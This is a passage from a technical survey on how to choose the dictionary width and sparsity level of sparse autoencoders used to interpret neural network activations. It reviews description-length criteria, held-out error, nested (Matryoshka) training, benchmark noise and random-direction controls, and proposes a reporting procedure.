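Fel and colleagues use the residual's variance λ in each direction and the tolerated variance δ to estimate how many bits the residual needs. In the standard formula, a direction needs ½ log₂(λ/δ) bits if λ is larger than δ and none otherwise. They replaced it with ½ log₂(1 + λ/δ), which avoids a sudden change at λ = δ. The two formulas agree for large residuals but not for small ones. If the residual has half the tolerated variance in each of the 768 directions, it needs no bits under the standard formula and 225 bits under the smooth one, which is two-thirds of the number needed to name 32 blocks. Under the smooth formula, a dictionary therefore still shortens the description of the residual by reducing errors that are already within the tolerance.

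Reducing the tolerated error from 20% to 10% adds half a bit to the description of the residual for every direction where the residual exceeds both limits, or up to 384 bits in total. The number of bits needed to name the active blocks stays the same. A stricter tolerance therefore makes it more worthwhile to add latents or activate more of them, and a dictionary that suits image classification may be too small for estimating depth if that task needs a stricter tolerance.

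Most codes for autoencoders also treat inputs as independent, although neighbouring tokens often share active latents. In 2010, Ramírez and Sapiro used a code for images in which the probability that a patch uses an atom depends on whether the patches to the left, above and diagonally above it used the same atom. This reduced the error in separating textures from 8.5% to 7.5%.

For language, the effect on the number of bits needed to name the active latents could be large. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens, in runs that last ten tokens on average. Coding each token separately takes H(0.01) = 0.081 bits per token. A code that uses the latent's state on the previous token needs only 0.016, because most of its bits mark where runs start and end. A latent that follows the topic of a passage would therefore take about a fifth as many bits to name, while one that responds to isolated words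 would take about as many as before. Using the new code could thus change which dictionary is selected from the same set of autoencoders, even with the same data and tolerance.

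## How can a dictionary size be chosen without a true count?

Teams that release sparse autoencoders usually pick a few widths in advance and check that the results are acceptable, rather than try to estimate how many features a model has. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, with targets of 80 and 160 active latents per token. When researchers do compare widths, the result depends on what they measure.

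### What the usual measures reward

One approach is to choose the dictionary size that gives the lowest reconstruction error for a fixed compute budget, as developers do with language models. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders this way, but they call the approach "arguably unprincipled" because researchers want an autoencoder for its latents, not its reconstructions. Under this approach, a team with more compute would also choose a wider dictionary for the same activations.

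Other researchers look at how many latents get used. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image generators, trained six dictionaries on the same 50,000 gradients with k = 32. As the width grew from 2,048 to 65,536, the number of latents in use rose from 1,497 to 9,228, but their share fell from 73% to 14%. *ELROND* chose the smallest dictionary as the most efficient. Since the share fell at every doubling, this rule would have favoured whichever width was the smallest tested. The number in use never levelled off, as with the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

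*Med-SegLens* (2026), which examines models that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation vectors. It chose the middle width as the best compromise between reconstruction, dead latents and interpretability. Someone who cared more about reconstruction could reasonably have chosen the widest.

One can also replace a network's activations with their reconstructions and measure how much the network's loss rises. He and colleagues found that L0 had little effect on the variance explained, but that a higher L0 generally did less harm to the network's performance. For the outputs of attention layers, the wider dictionary preserved performance less reliably than the narrower one. This measure can therefore favor a narrower dictionary, even though it includes no explicit penalty for width.

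Scores on tasks can favour different widths even for the same model. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested dictionaries with 320 to 2,560 latents on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Explanations scored best on the study's main measure of faithfulness to the model with 640 latents, but agreed best with clinical knowledge with 1,280. Leask and colleagues call the choice of width subjective and recommend trying several for each task. This is sensible for someone with a task, but an auditor who wants to know how many features are missing has no such score to optimise.

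### Why held-out error favours wide dictionaries

Measuring the error on new activations seems like a natural safeguard against fitting noise, since a latent that only fits noise shouldn't reduce that error. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained autoencoders with 32 active latents per token on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the width and the number of distinct activation vectors. The table gives the share of variance explained on a million held-out tokens.

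| Width N | 1 million distinct vectors, each used 128 times | Best result with 128 million training steps' worth of vectors | Best result with 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.580 | 0.639 | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 0.587 | 0.661 | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 0.586 | 0.665 | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | – | 0.673 | 0.720 |

With the largest budget, each doubling of the width still added 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. The gain disappeared only with a million distinct vectors, when the width doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 latents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar pattern in vectors that represent whole texts, where the error at a fixed k fell as a power of the width.

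A rough calculation shows why held-out error penalises width so little. Estimating q parameters raises the expected misfit on new data by about q. A decoder has about Nd entries and the n training vectors contain nd numbers, so estimating the decoder raises the error by a fraction of about N/n. With 1.28 billion vectors, estimating the extra decoder entries when going from 16,000 to 32,000 latents adds about 0.001% to the error, while the measured error fell by 8%. With a million vectors, the same step adds 1.6% and the next adds 3.2%, enough to cancel a small gain. Estimating the encoder's parameters increases the error further.

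Held-out error therefore behaves much like AIC. In the earlier calculation with g = 0.1 and a billion vectors, AIC selected 50 million latents, so a comparison of ordinary widths would never reach the width where held-out error starts to rise.

More data can't solve this problem, because feature splitting also lowers held-out error. In the example with three rays, a fourth latent reduces the error on new points as much as on old ones, since the encoder uses each new point as input when it selects a latent.

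Koriagin and colleagues use AIC, but to choose between two formulas for their curves. The formula in which wider dictionaries benefit less from repeated data had the better AIC by 77 points. This choice is closer to the kind of problem AIC was designed for, because it involves 96 results and only a handful of parameters.

The L1 penalty doesn't limit the width either. Suppose an activation vector is (3, 4). Two perpendicular latents along the axes need values of 3 and 4, a total of 7, while one latent pointing in the vector's direction needs only 5. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses this argument to show that, with enough latents, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every data point. Fewer latents are enough when many points share a direction. On cross-shaped data, an optimal dictionary used only four of its 30 latents, one for each arm. Real activation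 vectors vary too much to line up this way.

### Training several widths at once

Nested autoencoders, named Matryoshka after the Russian dolls, make it less important to pick the right width. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < N. Training minimises the sum

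‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(N)‖²

plus a term that revives dead latents. Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, so the smaller dictionaries have to work without help from the later latents.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with L" latent is among the first 2,000 and the "lion" latent comes much later. If the general latent stayed off for "lion", it would leave an error in every dictionary that doesn't yet include the "lion" latent. The encoder computes each latent's value only once for all the dictionaries, so the general latent also stays on in the full one.

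Bussmann and colleagues compared nested and ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Both had about 65,000 latents, with 40 active per token. The nested one contained four smaller dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048 latents.

| Measure | Nested | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first-letter features | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
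| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. Ranking the two by reconstruction error alone would have favoured the ordinary autoencoder, despite its much higher absorption.

Nested training makes an oversized dictionary less harmful, but it doesn't estimate N, because nothing in the loss indicates when to stop adding latents. The researcher still has to choose the largest width, the smaller sizes nested inside it, and L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

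### Choosing L0 together with the width

A dictionary of the right width can still learn the wrong directions if L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trace this to features that occur together. Suppose two perpendicular features have value 1 when present, and inputs with only the first, only the second and both are equally common. An autoencoder has two latents but may use only one per input. If its directions are correct, it misses one feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.33. Tilting the first latent 32° towards the second feature lowers the average to 0.13, because the tilted latent does slightly worse on inputs with only the first feature but much better on inputs with both.

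Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved for a simple case that training moves away from the correct dictionary when L0 is too low. They also simulated 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. When they allowed only five active latents, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Both dictionaries have the same width and L0, so AIC and BIC would penalise them equally and rank the incorrect, trained one higher because its error is lower.

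Their diagnostic is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features overlap more, which raises the average. In the simulation, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11, but for a dictionary with 25 latents it was lowest near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The best L0 therefore depends on the width, and comparing widths at a single L0 can disadvantage some of them.

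On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average overlap rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Individual latents were also best at detecting known concepts near that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. The diagnostic is less useful for finding an exact value, since one of the curves was nearly flat over a wide range. A low overlap also doesn't prove the directions are right, since random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B overlap by only about 0.017 on average.

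It seems safer to start with too many active latents (a high L0) than with too few. When the simulated autoencoder's L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, it learned the correct features, but when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong. We can't use description length at a fixed error to choose L0 for a given width, because changing L0 also changes the error.

### Benchmark scores and random directions

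Many interpretability benchmarks are too noisy to separate similar dictionaries, which limits their use if reconstruction error can't settle the choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, five times on the same autoencoder. The most precise test of how well one latent detects a concept could reliably distinguish scores 0.004 apart. At one setting of the TPP test, which measures whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, scores had to differ by 0.083 to be reliably distinguished, although the average score was 0.094.

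Chanin also trained four variants of a nested autoencoder with three random seeds each. On several tests, a different variant scored best with each seed. TPP and a related test, SCR, had worse problems, since at some settings their scores fell as training progressed. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. Bussmann and colleagues had cited high scores on these two tests in support of nested autoencoders. Those scores are now weak evidence, but Bussmann's absorption and splitting results come from different measures.

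Even a precise score may not show that an autoencoder has learned the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

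These directions weren't entirely random. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the starting direction. Random directions that couldn't turn at all give a harsher test. They lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.60 in another. Detection barely changed, and fixed and learned directions both scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225.

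A larger collection of random directions is more likely to contain one that happens to track a given concept, so a detection score can rise with width even if the extra latents have learned nothing. Training a control with fixed random directions at each width would show how much of the score depends on learning.

### Testing a rule on known features

Synthetic data can show whether a selection rule finds a known number of features, but the features need to be harder to recover than those in many earlier tests, which were independent and equally common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a simulation in which some of the 3,200 features are thousands of times more common than others. All four types of autoencoder had the correct width and explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, mostly the most common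 ones.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active per input. Some features tend to occur together, and about two-thirds belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if the more general feature above it is. Nested autoencoders detected the true features best but reconstructed the inputs poorly. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one after another, had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the true features poorly. When the same features had to share fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit autoencoders' reconstruction improved further, but their latents matched the true features even less well.

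The standard test uses autoencoders with 4,096 latents, so it can't show whether a rule would find the true 16,384. A researcher could generate the same data and train dictionaries on both sides of that number. Some changes would make this a fairer test of AIC or BIC:

- The data contain no noise, so the researcher should add an error that resembles the residual of real autoencoders, including its uneven size and direction.
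- The rarest features are active on about one input in 2,000. Over the benchmark's 200 million training samples, that gives around 100,000 examples each, far more than a rare feature in a language model might have.
- Every feature has one fixed direction, so the data don't test whether a rule counts one curved feature many times.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation would match a real language model. A rule for choosing dictionary size should therefore work over a range of plausible settings before anyone relies on it.

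### A procedure for choosing and reporting a width

The following steps use the criteria without assuming in advance that the selected width is a feature count.

1. State what the dictionary is for and how much error that use can tolerate. Someone studying a network's predictions could limit the rise in its loss when reconstructions replace the activations. Someone searching for rare features should also set a target for detecting rare concepts, because average error hardly reflects them.

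2. Train at least five widths, each twice the previous one, with three seeds per width. Try several values of L0 at every width and discard those where the decoder directions overlap sharply more. In the experiments of Koriagin and colleagues, autoencoders needed about 1,200 distinct activation vectors per latent to come within half a percentage point of their best explained variance, so the widest dictionary determines how much data to collect. Add a control with fixed random directions at each width.

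3. Report the criterion in full. This includes the likelihood, the noise variance and whether it was fixed or estimated, the sample size after allowing for related tokens, and everything that counts towards complexity. Decoder entries, latent values and the naming of active latents should appear separately. Show the whole curve, and if the best width is the largest or smallest tested, say that the criterion found no minimum.

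4. Repeat the selection with ten times as many tokens and new seeds. If the result is a feature count, the selected width should stay nearly the same, and most latents should reappear between runs. Small changes in L0 or the assumed noise variance shouldn't change it much either.

5. Apply the same rule to synthetic data with similar dimensions, sparsity, frequencies and residuals. Use at least two true sizes, such as 16,384 and 65,536, to see whether the selected width follows the truth. Then try Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations. These data have no sparse features, so a rule that confidently selects a stable width for them is responding to something else.

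If a width fails step 4 or 5, the researcher can still use the narrowest dictionary that meets the requirements from step 1, and should report its size as a design choice.
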